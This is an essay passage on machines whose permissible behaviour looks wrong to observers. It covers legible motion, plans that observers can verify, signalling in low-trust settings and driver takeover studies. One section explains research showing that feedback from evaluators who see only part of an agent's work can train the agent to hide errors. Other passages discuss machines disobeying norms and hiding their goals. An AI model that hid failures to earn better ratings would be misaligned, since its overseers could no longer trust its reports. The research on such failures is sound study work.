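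On this account, a delivery robot that waits for the green signal at an empty road is useful because it helps preserve the evidence that people use to judge whether rules hold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether large numbers of self-driving cars that ignored silly rules would have the same effect as removing those rules, and leave the question open. They also argue that when following every rule would have serious drawbacks, a machine should keep the important rules and compromise on the silly ones.

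A machine would first have to learn rules that people seldom write down. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests whether language models can infer 48 arbitrary norms, such as writing more than 400 words, from how a community interacts.

The model helps the driver at the crossing less than it might seem to, because people in the model's group learn how many of their neighbours punish violations, while he wants to know about this particular car. A car can obey every traffic light on an empty road and still fail to detect a woman in a dark coat. Its record at the lights is good evidence that it will detect pedestrians only if the faults that would make it miss them would also make it run the lights.

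### Whose suspicions count, and who pays

Forbidding a machine to do anything that looks wrong gives power to the people watching it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take an example from the Awá people of Brazil, whose men make arrows between 1.4 and 1.7 metres long and use only dark feathers. One man makes his 2.3 metres long, with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village. His arrows harm nobody, but a machine that avoided whatever looked wrong to the village would not make them.

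That may be acceptable for arrows. But suppose a delivery robot serves a hostel for refugees, and the neighbours assume that anything carried in after dark is stolen. The constraint seems to require the robot to stop delivering at night. The residents would lose a service because of what other people believe about them, much as Pompeia lost her marriage.

A defender of the constraint can reply that it should refer to a reasonable observer, who lacks the robot's information but knows the norms and doesn't judge people by their address. This deals with the injustice but makes the constraint less effective at preventing interference, because the person who blocks the robot's path is the actual neighbour. Designers probably need to study actual neighbours to predict interference, and use the reasonable observer to decide what they can fairly ask the residents to give up. The robot might display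 the delivery company's name and light up its cargo box, which requires no sacrifice from the residents, but it should keep delivering.

Clear conduct also inconveniences the people the machine serves. If the car brakes at 48 metres, it takes about a second and a half longer to reach the line than if it brakes at 28. Over 40 crossings that adds a minute, less any time the car would have spent waiting for pedestrians anyway. Passengers who trusted the car all along are delayed because of other people's suspicions.

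The best reply is that mistaken overrides harm passengers too. In the earlier example, relying on a sign of compliance instead of the suspicious sight cut total harm from 1,180 to 590 units per 1,000 runs. Giving the sign is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than 0.59 units of harm per run, about a seventeenth of the harm of a needless swerve. If it adds more, the car should do the permissible thing that looks bad. This reply works, but it treats the constraint as one consideration to weigh among others. Benn and Grastien's adjustments for probability and risk seem to allow that reading. The reply also averages harm across people, although the passenger who loses the minute and the cyclist who escapes the swerve may be different people.

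### When the right act is a visible violation

*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines disobedience as intentional violation of a norm and gives two examples that the machine can justify. A driverless taxi speeds through a 50 km/h zone because its passenger is having a medical emergency. A robot guide dog, told to go forward at a green crossing signal, moves the opposite way because it has detected a car running the red light. The guide dog's owner can't see the car, so the robot seems to him to be failing at its job, but a robot that avoided looking wrong would have led him into the road.

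A rule can also stop applying while the sign for it is still up. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of an "emergency vehicles only" sign after the emergency is over. A car that drives past it is acting correctly but appears to be breaking the rule. Such cases may become more common as designers rely less on fixed rules. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its models as weighing rules, which are predictable and easy to evaluate, against judgment, which can adapt to new situations. An observer can often check from outside whether a machine followed a rule, but needs to know the machine's reasons to check its judgment.

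Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish four types of disobedience, and propose a different institutional response to each.

| Type | Example | Attitude to being seen | Argument offered | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | Prefers to hide | No justification | Sanction, and a check on the monitoring |
| Justified exception | A taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | Indifferent | Why it should escape sanction | Record the breach and waive the sanction |
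| Civil disobedience | A user posts banned images that show breast self-examination | Wants to be seen | Why the rule should change | Sanction, and log a case for reform |
| Trolling | A car always speeds to show that its rich owner can ignore fines | Wants to be seen | None | Sanction, and ignore it when reforming rules |

The two speeding taxis could look identical from the pavement, even though one is committing a direct violation and the other is making a justified exception. Only the first taxi's decision to speed depends on a low chance of being seen. This is a problem for the constraint against looking wrong, because a taxi that followed it would rush its passenger to hospital on an empty road but slow down when a police car came into view. Its conduct would then depend on who was watching, as it does in a direct violation.

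A defender of the constraint might blame the law instead, since the taxi's speeding was illegal and therefore never permissible. But if the law were amended to allow speeding in a medical emergency, the speeding would be permissible and still look wrong to everyone outside the taxi, so only the constraint would prevent it.

A better reply is that the machine should do the right thing in the clearest way available. The taxi keeps speeding, but it switches on its hazard lights, alerts the emergency services and keeps a record. Under Slavkovik and colleagues' scheme, an institution waives a sanction only if the justification is relevant to the breach, consistent with the account of what happened and not contradicted by reliable evidence. These checks discourage invented emergencies, but they come after the event, and the scheme assumes that the institution makes no mistakes. A police officer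 at the roadside has none of this evidence and may well stop the taxi.

Slavkovik and colleagues also show how a machine could consider how its actions look to observers without letting observers veto them. In their method, a reason can support an option, count against its alternative, or do both. An option is allowable if the support for it at least equals the weight against it, and required if the alternative is not allowable. In the case of the banned images, open protest has 8 units of support and 3 against it. Obeying the ban has 4 units of support and 5 against it, so protest is required.

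One reason in that sum is that protest is an open and intelligible stance, which adds 2 units to the support for protest and 1 to the weight against obeying. Without this reason, protest would still be allowable, by 6 to 3, but no longer required, because obeying would have 4 units for it and 4 against. The weights are only illustrative, but it seems about right that appearances can tip the choice between acts that are already defensible and can't make a right act wrong.

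Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, describe a case where the nearest observer would be a poor guide. They compare five designs for a simulated rescue vehicle that has orders to save one victim, John, and comes across others. A design that avoids hazard zones and takes any chance of a further rescue turns aside for Sheila and misses John's deadline. The design they call dutiful doesn't turn aside, because it would then fail to rescue John. It reaches John, then picks up a third victim, Max. In their experiments the dutiful design completed a high share of its assigned rescues while making extra ones and respecting the norms. A bystander near Sheila who knew nothing of John would think the dutiful vehicle callous and the other humane. It is arguable whether a prior commitment should decide which of two people is saved, but the bystander's impression shouldn't settle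 that question.

### Training a machine to look good

The arguments so far assume that a designer states the constraint and the machine follows it. Many machines instead learn how to behave from people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of a machine's behaviour, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study cases where these people see only part of the behaviour, so training favours whatever looks best to them.

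They define two ways this can go wrong. Each compares the trained behaviour with a reference, which here is the truly best behaviour. The evaluator's overestimate is the amount by which she rates an episode above its true value, and her underestimate is the amount by which she rates it below.

- Deceptive inflation means that the average overestimate is larger than under the reference behaviour, and the average rating is higher.
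- Overjustification means that the average underestimate is smaller than under the reference behaviour, and the average true value is lower.

In one of their examples, a software agent is installing a package and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can skip the installation, try it normally, or try it with error messages suppressed. If the log is silent, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the package or hid a failure. As an invented illustration, suppose an attempt succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 6, a visible failure −6, skipping 0, and a hidden failure −8 because the user then builds on a broken system. The evaluator thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure, so she rates it at −0.8.

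| What the agent does | True average value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the package | 0 | −0.8 |
| Tries it with errors shown | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Tries it with errors hidden | 0.4 | 3.28 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. The evaluator could prevent this by being more suspicious, but she would have to believe there is more than a 75% chance that silence hides a failure.

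Too much suspicion causes overjustification. Suppose now that the installation always works and is worth 6, and that a normal log doesn't report success. A long, detailed log would prove the success but take reading time that lowers the value to the user by 1. An evaluator who thinks a normal log is equally likely to mean that the package was installed or skipped rates that log at 3 and the long one at 5. The agent learns to write long logs, and the true value falls from 6 to 5. More trust doesn't reliably fix this. In experiments by Lang and colleagues, the agent switched to skipping the installation as the evaluator's trust in a normal log rose. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole hour's meeting proving how much work he did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

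Lang and colleagues prove that, when the evaluator's view is fully determined by what happened, at least one of the two failures must occur whenever training prefers a worse behaviour to the truly best one. Average rating minus average true value always equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The preferred behaviour has a higher rating and a lower true value than the best behaviour, so this difference is larger for the preferred behaviour. Either its overestimate is larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimate is smaller, which is overjustification. Their experiments used simulated evaluators on tasks about as small as these, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real systems fail this way.

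Benn and Grastien's constraint seems safer because an act must be permissible before its appearance is considered. If concealing errors is impermissible, no rating can justify it. But permissible acts can still inflate a person's confidence in the machine. For example, no rule forbids a car from slowing slightly at every faint detection, including those it is about to lose, but doing so might make its driver more confident than he should be.

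Overjustification is the more obvious danger, since the constraint requires a machine to sacrifice something to look good. The evaluators in the model only give ratings, so looking good adds nothing to the true value of an episode. But a driver can swerve, and the true value of a late stop includes the risk that he will. Early braking therefore raises the true value if it prevents more harm than it causes, and in that case it isn't overjustification by definition. Stopping for everyone near a kerb probably is overjustification.

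The protection also depends on where the machine gets its standard of what is permissible. If it learns that standard from the same partly informed evaluators, it learns what looks permissible to them, and the requirement that an act be permissible, which was supposed to come first, disappears. Writing the rules in advance, as in the planning work of Grastien and colleagues, avoids this problem where it is possible.

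Lang and colleagues tried a training method that accounts for what the evaluator can't see. In four small test cases where standard training failed, it found the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. The method needs an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs, and even then her feedback sometimes can't settle what she wants. They also suggest combining a few expensive evaluations based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information. That would suit the constraint well, because reviewers with the raw camera footage could judge whether the car's conduct was permissible, while people who had seen only the driver's view judged whether it looked permissible. A good score from the second group should never make up for a bad one from the reviewers.

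## Planning behaviour that an observer can recognise as permissible

To apply the constraint that Benn and Grastien defend, a planning program must be able to predict how behaviour will look, so it needs a model of how people interpret what they see.

People usually infer someone's goal by asking which goal would make his actions sensible. An onlooker who sees a man pour coffee beans into a grinder infers that he wants coffee. Someone who already knows that he wants coffee reasons in the other direction and expects him to reach for the beans. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) uses these inferences to define two properties of robot motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it from the motion.

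Predictable motion is not always legible. An engineer who knows that the car at the crossing always brakes at 28 metres can fully predict its approach, but the driver can't tell what it will do.

### Inferring a goal from part of a movement

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that observers expect a robot to move efficiently. They measure efficiency with a cost C, such as the length of the path, and score the predictability of a path as exp(−C), so the cheapest path to a known goal is the most predictable one. For an observer who doesn't know the goal, they use Bayes' rule:

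P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal).

The first term on the right depends on how wasteful the path so far would be for a robot with that goal. Dragan and Srinivasa add up all the ways in which the robot could finish its movement. Keeping only the cheapest way gives a simpler version:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour).

The detour is the length of the path so far, plus the shortest distance from there to the goal, minus the shortest distance from the start to the goal.

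In an invented example, a green object and a red one stand 20 cm apart, with the green one on the right. A robot's hand starts 50 cm in front of the midpoint between them and is reaching for the green one. Each centimetre of travel adds a penalty of 0.2, and the observer initially considers the two objects equally likely targets. The direct path is 51.0 cm long. A path that first bends outwards, through a point 12 cm to the right of the start and 22 cm forward, is 53.1 cm long.

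| Share of the path completed | Probability of green on the direct path | Probability of green on the bent path |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Half | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Three quarters | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The bent path is less predictable, because it is 4% longer than it needs to be, but it reveals the goal sooner. A single score for legibility averages these probabilities over the movement, as *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out:

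Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The function f gives early moments more weight because a correct guess is more useful when most of the movement is still to come. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the three rows of the table, the direct path scores 0.65 and the bent path 0.75.

*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) reports that, in studies with novice users, exaggerating the motion helped only up to a limit. Beyond it, the motion confused people, and they became less confident that they knew what the robot intended. The paper therefore limits how unpredictable the planner's paths can be. The formula doesn't produce this limit by itself. If the hand swings out even further, to a point 30 cm to the right and 25 cm forward, the calculated probability that it is going for the green object rises to 0.95. This is because the formula allows for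 only two explanations, and a wide swing to the right is even more wasteful for a hand that is going for the red object.

Other planners try to change an observer's beliefs through whole sequences of actions. *Action Selection for Transparent Planning* (MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that has to spell BASH with letter blocks while an observer thinks it might be spelling HABS. The efficient first move is to put the H aside, which suits both words. The planner makes the robot pick up the S instead, because doing so at that point is efficient only for spelling BASH. It will even move the robot away from its goal if that conveys the goal sooner. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) reviews a less drastic method, which steers the search by a weighted average of estimates for all the candidate goals. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026),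 the robot helps a user and has no goal of its own, so its motion shows which goal it has inferred for her, and the amount of control it takes shows how confident it is. She can then correct a wrong guess before the robot has gone far.

### The truck and the forbidden crossing

A machine can break a rule while pursuing an acceptable goal, so knowing the goal isn't enough to tell whether its behaviour is permissible. Grastien and colleagues therefore compare whole plans. In their example, a truck leaves depot D with a package, has to deliver it to T and return, and must not cross C while carrying it. After the delivery, it may cross C. At B1, B2 and B3 the truck can send a notification, which costs 0.1. Each notification records the place but not the time or direction of travel, and the observer receives them in the order the truck sent them.

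The cheapest trip, D-C-T-C-D, breaks the rule because the truck carries the package through C on the way out. The cheapest permissible route is D-B1-T-C-D, which uses C only for the empty return. If the truck sends a notification at B1, the observer learns that it passed B1, but not whether it was on the way out or on the way back. She would get the same notification if the truck had carried the package through C and returned through B1 (D-C-T-B1-D).

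A second notification point on the same road removes this doubt. A truck that follows D-B2-B3-T-C-D reports B2 and then B3, whereas one that comes home along that road reports B3 and then B2. The truck could still break the rule and leave the right record by driving D-C-D-B2-B3-T-C-D. On this route it takes the package into C, turns round, and then makes the whole permissible trip. Grastien and colleagues use the pointlessness of this detour in their test.

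Their test compares the cost of a permissible plan with the cost of the cheapest impermissible plan that leaves the same record. The permissible plan is acceptable if

cost of impermissible plan − cost of permissible plan ≥ δ,

where δ is a threshold that the designer sets. To find such a plan, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Find the cheapest permissible plan.
2. Find the cheapest impermissible plan with the same record.
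3. If the impermissible plan costs at least δ more, return the permissible plan.
4. Otherwise, forbid that record and start again.

To illustrate the search, suppose that D to C costs 1 and C to T costs 3. The road through B1 costs 3 on each side of B1. On the other road, D to B2 costs 2, B2 to B3 costs 3, and B3 to T costs 2. Costs are the same in both directions, the truck can send at most one notification each time it passes a point, and δ is 1.

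| Round | Permissible plan | Record | Cost | Cheapest impermissible plan with that record | Cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D-B1-T-C-D | None | 10 | D-C-T-C-D | 8 | −2 |
| 2 | D-B1-T-C-D | B1 | 10.1 | D-C-T-B1-D | 10.1 | 0 |
| 3 | D-B2-B3-T-C-D | B2 | 11.1 | D-C-T-B3-B2-D | 11.1 | 0 |
| 4 | D-B2-B3-T-C-D | B3 | 11.1 | D-C-T-B3-B2-D | 11.1 | 0 |
| 5 | D-B2-B3-T-C-D | B2, B3 | 11.2 | D-C-D-B2-B3-T-C-D | 13.2 | 2 |

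The search stops in round 5. The truck's plan cost is 1.2 (12%) higher than for a permissible trip without notifications, but the two notifications let the observer tell that the truck probably kept the rule.

If the designer had set δ at 3, no plan would have passed. Before any permissible trip, the truck could take the package into C and back, which costs 2 and leaves no record, so the gap can never exceed 2. The four steps would keep forbidding one record after another until the designer imposed a limit on cost. Letting the truck send notifications from C wouldn't help, because a truck that had broken the rule could leave them unsent. The observer would need a source of information the truck doesn't control, such as a camera at C.

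The test assumes that the truck minimises cost. This is reasonable if the observer suspects it of taking a forbidden short cut, since a short cut would not make the trip longer. It is a poor assumption if somebody has a reason to bring the package to C, such as letting a buyer there inspect the goods. The extra 2 units might then be worth it to the truck's owner, and the record of B2 followed by B3 would prove little. But the observer has to assume something about motives, because if she took every possible route equally seriously, she would have to suspect that every permissible trip included the detour into C.

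One way to choose δ is to use the exponential rule from the reaching example. Suppose the observer considers only the two matching plans, thinks them equally likely before allowing for cost, and counts one unit of the truck's cost as one unit in the exponent. With a gap of 0, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the truck broke the rule. A gap of 2 lowers this to about 12%. If she investigates whenever the chance is above 0.091, the driver's threshold at the crossing, a gap of 2 is not enough and δ should be about 2.3. If she started with a 2% suspicion instead, she wouldn't investigate even with a gap of 0.

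Grastien and colleagues report that deciding whether an acceptable plan exists is EXPSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as difficult as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. Ordinary planning problems of this kind need only polynomially growing memory, although solving them can still take a very long time.

A description with 20 yes-or-no facts allows about a million different situations, and one with 40 allows about a trillion. For every promising plan, the planner also has to check that no efficient impermissible plan leaves the same record. The result describes the worst case, so a planner can still solve small problems like the truck's. Grastien and colleagues describe their experimental results as preliminary. A delivery company could run such a search overnight for a fixed set of roads, but a car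 has perhaps a second or two before its driver grabs the wheel.

### Showing what a robot will avoid

The truck's observer misses most of what the truck does but can assume that it is trying to save money. Other observers see everything a machine does but distrust its intentions. Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026), in *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*, give the example of a cleaning robot whose user worries that it will steal valuables from her safe on behalf of its programmers. They point out that if she is convinced the robot means her harm, its assurances are unlikely to calm her.

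Rani and colleagues use the term "normative contract" for each thing the user expects the robot not to do. Formally, a contract pairs a situation with an action that the robot must not take in it, such as opening the safe when standing in front of it. The user's mistrust is the probability she assigns to the robot breaking a contract. A signalling policy is a way of behaving that lowers this mistrust on average.

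Ordinary legible motion is meant to show the robot's true goal, but its formula works only if that goal is on the observer's list of possibilities. Rani and colleagues drop this requirement. The user doesn't need to know that the robot is heading for a dirty patch of floor, as long as she can see that it isn't heading for the safe.

Their method first works out the best behaviour for an imaginary robot whose only aim is to break the contracts. This gives every action in every situation a score, Q, for how well it would serve that aim. Suppose opening the safe is worth 1 and every step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. For a robot four moves from the safe, a step towards it has a Q of 0.9⁴, or 0.66, and a step away has a Q of 0.9⁶, or 0.53. Locking the door to the safe's room from outside has a Q of 0, because the robot can then never reach the safe.

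Rani and colleagues use these scores to plan two kinds of reassuring behaviour:

- In preemptive commitment, the robot first gets itself into a position from which it can't break any contract, for example by locking the door, and then does its job. The planner replaces the robot's usual rewards with a heavy penalty until it has reached such a position.
- In legible avoidance, the robot chooses actions with low Q scores throughout, subject to achieving a required amount of its task. Without that requirement, it could reassure the user by doing nothing at all.

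Preemptive commitment and legible avoidance can conflict. If the door is close to the safe, the robot must walk towards the valuables to lock it. Preemptive commitment allows this, but legible avoidance evaluates each step separately, so the locked door at the end does not count in favour of the approach. Preemptive commitment is also impossible where the robot can always return to the safe. In two of the four simulated environments that Rani and colleagues tested, the robot could not commit itself because there was no door to close.

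Their guarantee for legible avoidance is weak. They prove that it lowers mistrust for at least one required amount of task completion, but the proof sets that amount to zero, so it doesn't cover a robot that has to do something useful. Legible avoidance also takes longer to compute. On grids of at most 112 squares, plans for preemptive commitment took less than 0.05 seconds, about the same as ordinary plans, whereas those for legible avoidance took between 0.14 and 24 seconds. The slowest case was a 6 by 6 grid, but a 10 by 10 version took 0.17 seconds at the same setting, so grid size is a poor guide to how long the planner will need.

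Rani and colleagues then tested the behaviour on 30 people. Each participant played a caretaker protecting a valuable item, and was told that an unknown person, whose intentions were also unknown, had sent in a robot. The participant watched three simulated robots that were supposed to reach a goal while avoiding the item, and could stop any of them. One robot followed the most efficient route, one used legible avoidance and one used preemptive commitment.

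| Robot's behaviour | Participants who stopped it, out of 30 | Average rating of its intent to do damage, from 1 to 7 | Average overall trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient route | 4 | 2.40 | 4.70 |
| Legible avoidance | 2 | 1.40 | 4.93 |
| Preemptive commitment | 8 | 2.47 | 4.43 |

Participants saw significantly less intent to do damage in the robot that used legible avoidance than in either of the others. They also found it more predictable. Its advantages in overall trust and in how safe people felt about letting it act on its own were not statistically significant.

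Participants most often stopped the robot that used preemptive commitment, which made itself unable to do harm. Rani and colleagues suggest that this was because its route took it closer to the valuable item, and they compare it to people disposing of dangerous objects, who can look like a threat. If participants stop the robot before it reaches the door, they prevent the action that would have made the item safe.

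There were too few stops to settle much, and Rani and colleagues report no significance test for them. Because everyone watched all three behaviours, the p-value for a difference depends on how many people stopped more than one robot. For eight stops against two, an exact test would give a p-value between 0.03 and 0.11. Four against two could easily be chance. The study therefore gives some evidence that preemptive commitment provokes needless overrides, but very little that legible avoidance leads to fewer of them than the efficient route.

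None of the three robots was trying to do damage, so the study also can't show whether legible avoidance would make people slower to stop a robot that was trying to steal. It might, because such a robot could easily imitate that avoidance. Rani and colleagues explain that a signal is reliable when a bad actor would lose too much by sending it. A robot that plans to rob the safe loses only a few moves if it steps away first, but it can't carry out the robbery if it locks itself out. Locking itself out was therefore the more trustworthy signal, even though it looked worse.

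### When observers differ from the model

A planner predicts what an observer will conclude by using the costs, norms and kinds of failure that its designer has assumed. Dragan and Srinivasa say that a key challenge is finding the cost function each observer expects. In the truck example, a small difference in costs can undo the plan. The chosen route passes the test because a detour into C and back would cost 2. Suppose the observer believes that C is just round the corner from the depot, at a cost of 0.2 each way. The gap is then only 0.4 for her, which is below δ, so she finds the route ambiguous although the planner has labelled it acceptable.

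Observers can also differ in how much waste they tolerate. MacNally and colleagues tested their planner with three models of the observer, which they call stereotypes. The strictest considers a goal possible only if everything the robot has done fits an optimal plan for it. Another considers a goal less likely the more the robot's actions add to the effort of reaching it, and the third counts how many of a goal's required steps the robot has already taken. The planner conveyed its goals faster than ordinary planners did, but all these observers were programs. The choice of stereotype could matter a great deal in the reaching example, where the tolerant observer finds the bent path clearer than the direct one. The strictest observer would conclude that the hand was going for neither object, because the bent path is not the shortest route to either.

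A machine on a street has several observers at once, each seeing it from a different angle. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) accounts for multiple observers when planning motion that is either easy or hard to read, so the same mathematics can also help a machine hide its goal. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) studies robots that pass people in a hallway, where distraction changes how legible motion affects people. A planner designed for an attentive observer will put the crucial evidence early in the movement, when a distracted person may be looking elsewhere.

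Designers can avoid much of this guesswork by telling the observer what to look for. *Optimizing pathfinding for goal legibility and recognition in cooperative partially observable environments* (Bernardini, Fagnani and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to plan routes for robots in places such as an automated warehouse, where sensors cover only some of the floor. The routes overlap as little as possible, and the supervisor has a table that matches each distinctive sequence of sensor readings to a destination. She can start watching a robot halfway through its trip, wait for a sequence in the table and look up where the robot is going. The truck's observer could have a similar rule, such as "B2 before B3 means it went round C on the way out". This method suits trained staff, but not a pedestrian who meets a delivery robot for the first time and has no table to consult.

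Explaining the code doesn't resolve the conflict when observers hold a different norm. Suppose residents of C think the truck shouldn't drive through C, loaded or empty. The planner's route breaks that rule on every return trip. To comply, the truck would have to drive through B1 in both directions and send both notifications. With the costs above, this raises the total from 11.2 to 12.2. The planner can make this change only if someone has given it the residents' rule.

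Faults are the hardest case for these methods, because a faulty machine doesn't choose the lowest-cost way to break a rule. Suppose the truck reaches T by the acceptable route, but its cargo door jams and the package stays on board. When the truck drives home through C, it breaks the rule, even though it has followed the route D-B2-B3-T-C-D with the same two notifications and at the same cost of 11.2. The acceptability test misses this because it compares plans that complete the delivery, and here the delivery fails. Whatever route the truck takes, an observer who worries about the door needs evidence from T that the package has left the truck.

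The possibility of a fault also explains why an exaggerated reach fails. Suppose the observer in the reaching example starts with a 2% probability that the arm is faulty and divides the rest equally between the two objects. She thinks a faulty arm is as likely to take any given path as a working arm is to take the direct one. When the hand reaches the bend in the 53.1 cm path, her probability of a fault is about 5%. At the far point of the wide swing, where the two-goal formula gave a 95% chance of green, it is 68%. An observer with an override threshold of 9.1% would allow the first reach and stop the second.

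The right signal also depends on what the observer suspects. The imaginary robot that Rani and colleagues use as a benchmark is competent and hostile, so moving away from the safe is evidence that the real robot is not like it. The driver at the crossing suspects that the car has failed to detect something, not that it is hostile, so even a slight early slowing reassures him. The same slowing would mean little to someone who feared that the car was hostile, because it could speed up again.

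Designers who can't write down a good model of the observer might instead ask a language model how an observer would judge the robot's behaviour. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, using GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI models that much more capable ones have since replaced. They wrote 20 short situations, with four kinds of robot behaviour in each of five settings, and asked the models whether a human observer would find the behaviour, for example, legible or predictable. On the plain versions of these situations, GPT-4's answers closely matched those of 100 human participants.

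Verma and colleagues then added a sentence to each situation stating that the human observer could not see the robot. This made "Can't say" the correct answer, but GPT-4 gave it in only one of the 20 cases. GPT-4 also did worse when they added irrelevant details, such as a label on the robot that the observer hadn't read. When they repeated the same question ten times, its answers switched between yes and no. Some switching was to be expected, because they had set the model to a high level of randomness. In a follow-up with blurred video of a real robot, 75% of 20 human participants correctly chose "Can't say". A version of GPT-4 that could process images got the question wrong, even though it wrote that it couldn't see the robot.

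That failure matters for partial observation because a stand-in for the truck's observer must ignore everything it knows about the route except the notifications. The 2023 version of GPT-4 judged the robot's behaviour as if the person could see it. The result doesn't show how current models would perform.

More recently, *NormAct* (2026) tested a related ability, noticing a norm that nobody has mentioned. It gave three planners for embodied agents, such as household robots, ordinary tasks to which a social norm also applied. Over 1,650 trials without any hint, they achieved the task 67.4% of the time but followed the norm only 24.7% of the time. Most often, in 779 trials, they completed the task but broke the norm. For the norm of returning shared objects, compliance was 0% without a hint and 50% with a specific one.

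When the planners received a specific hint in every task, overall compliance rose to 63.8%. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that they overlook the norm, which is easier to fix than an inability to follow it. But even with the hint, they broke the norm in more than a third of trials, and an observer who intervened in those trials to protect it would have judged the machine's behaviour correctly.

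## Experiments on when people take over and whether explanations reduce it

A planner can make a machine's behaviour easier to interpret, but observers who understand that behaviour better won't necessarily intervene less. The direct way to test this is to let people take over and count how often they do, but few experiments do so. Some record key presses instead, and in one, the researchers told participants not to take over.

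Much of the research measures how people in a driving simulator respond when the car asks them to take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that many takeovers at Level 2 happen without a request. Drivers also take over for reasons other than fear. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), a study from Porsche, cites road recordings in which most driver-initiated takeovers were voluntary adjustments, such as changing the car's speed in a curve. When drivers take over simply because they want to go faster, they have no doubts that an explanation could resolve.

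The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Simulator experiments are therefore probably better evidence of what makes people more or less likely to take over than of how fast they would do it on a road.

### Following or rejecting the car's advice

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, model how a driver decides whether to follow an automated car's suggestion. They first asked 315 people in China to imagine three situations: choosing a route, overtaking a slow car, and avoiding a possible collision at an intersection. For each combination of suggestion and choice, people rated what they would gain or lose on a scale from −10 to 10, assuming that the suggestion was correct. These are the average ratings for the collision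 task:

| Driver's choice | The car suggests avoiding | The car suggests not avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Don't avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

The model weights these ratings by how often the car is right. Suppose the car suggests not avoiding, and let q be the probability that this is a mistake. Following the suggestion is worth 2.77(1 − q) − 3.96q on average, and avoiding anyway is worth 0.25(1 − q) + 5.57q. Avoiding is better if 9.53q > 2.52(1 − q), which happens when q is above 2.52/12.05, or about 0.21. This is the override threshold C/(C + H) again, with C and H taken from people's ratings. If the car suggests avoiding, the driver should reject the suggestion only if the probability that it is a mistake is above 0.79.

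Actual achieved gain is the total of these weighted ratings for the choices a driver makes. Optimal perceived gain is the highest total she could have reached. The gap between them measures how far her choices fall short of the best available by these ratings.

In the next study, 54 people watched simulated drives on a monitor. At the start of each drive, a voice told them how accurate the system was (60%, 90% or 99%). It later described the situation and made a suggestion, and they pressed one key to follow it or another to go against it. Going against it was the closest they could come to an override. They never saw what happened next. They took 3.5 seconds on average to respond, and their gain was 15.4% below the optimum.

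People followed the suggestions more often when the stated accuracy was higher, but still at a lower rate than that accuracy. Based on the average ratings, they followed too few. At 90% accuracy, q is 0.1, which is too low to justify rejecting a suggestion in any of the three tasks, so the best policy is to follow every one. Participants may have been matching how often they followed the suggestions to how often the suggestions were right, as people often do when guessing at uncertain events.

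Zhang and colleagues then tested another 54 people under time limits, with the stated accuracy fixed at 90%. The gap was 24.4% when people had 2.5 seconds to choose, 38.4% with 1.5 seconds and 48.8% with half a second. Under the shortest limit, participants followed the collision suggestions more often and were more likely to choose the cautious option in the other two tasks. One participant said, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear." The driver at the crossing also has about 1.5 seconds, but nobody has told him that he has a decision to make.

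The ratings should be interpreted with some caution. The questionnaire warned people that overtaking against the car's suggestion could cause an accident, yet they rated doing so at +0.55 and staying behind when the car suggested overtaking at −2.74. Either they minded delay more than danger or some of them misunderstood the question. In the later studies, the model also evaluated participants' choices using the questionnaire's average ratings, so some of their apparent mistakes may only reflect different preferences.

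A final study with eight people tested an alarm of three beeps before the suggestion. Participants reached 79.0% of the optimum when the alarm sounded only in situations where earlier participants had chosen badly, 40.5% when it sounded every time, and 29.0% when it never sounded. One participant said that continuous beeping had made people indifferent to it. The differences are large, but the sample is very small. The 29.0% is also well below the 51% that the earlier group reached with only half a second to choose, so the baseline seems unstable.

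### Trust that changes during a drive

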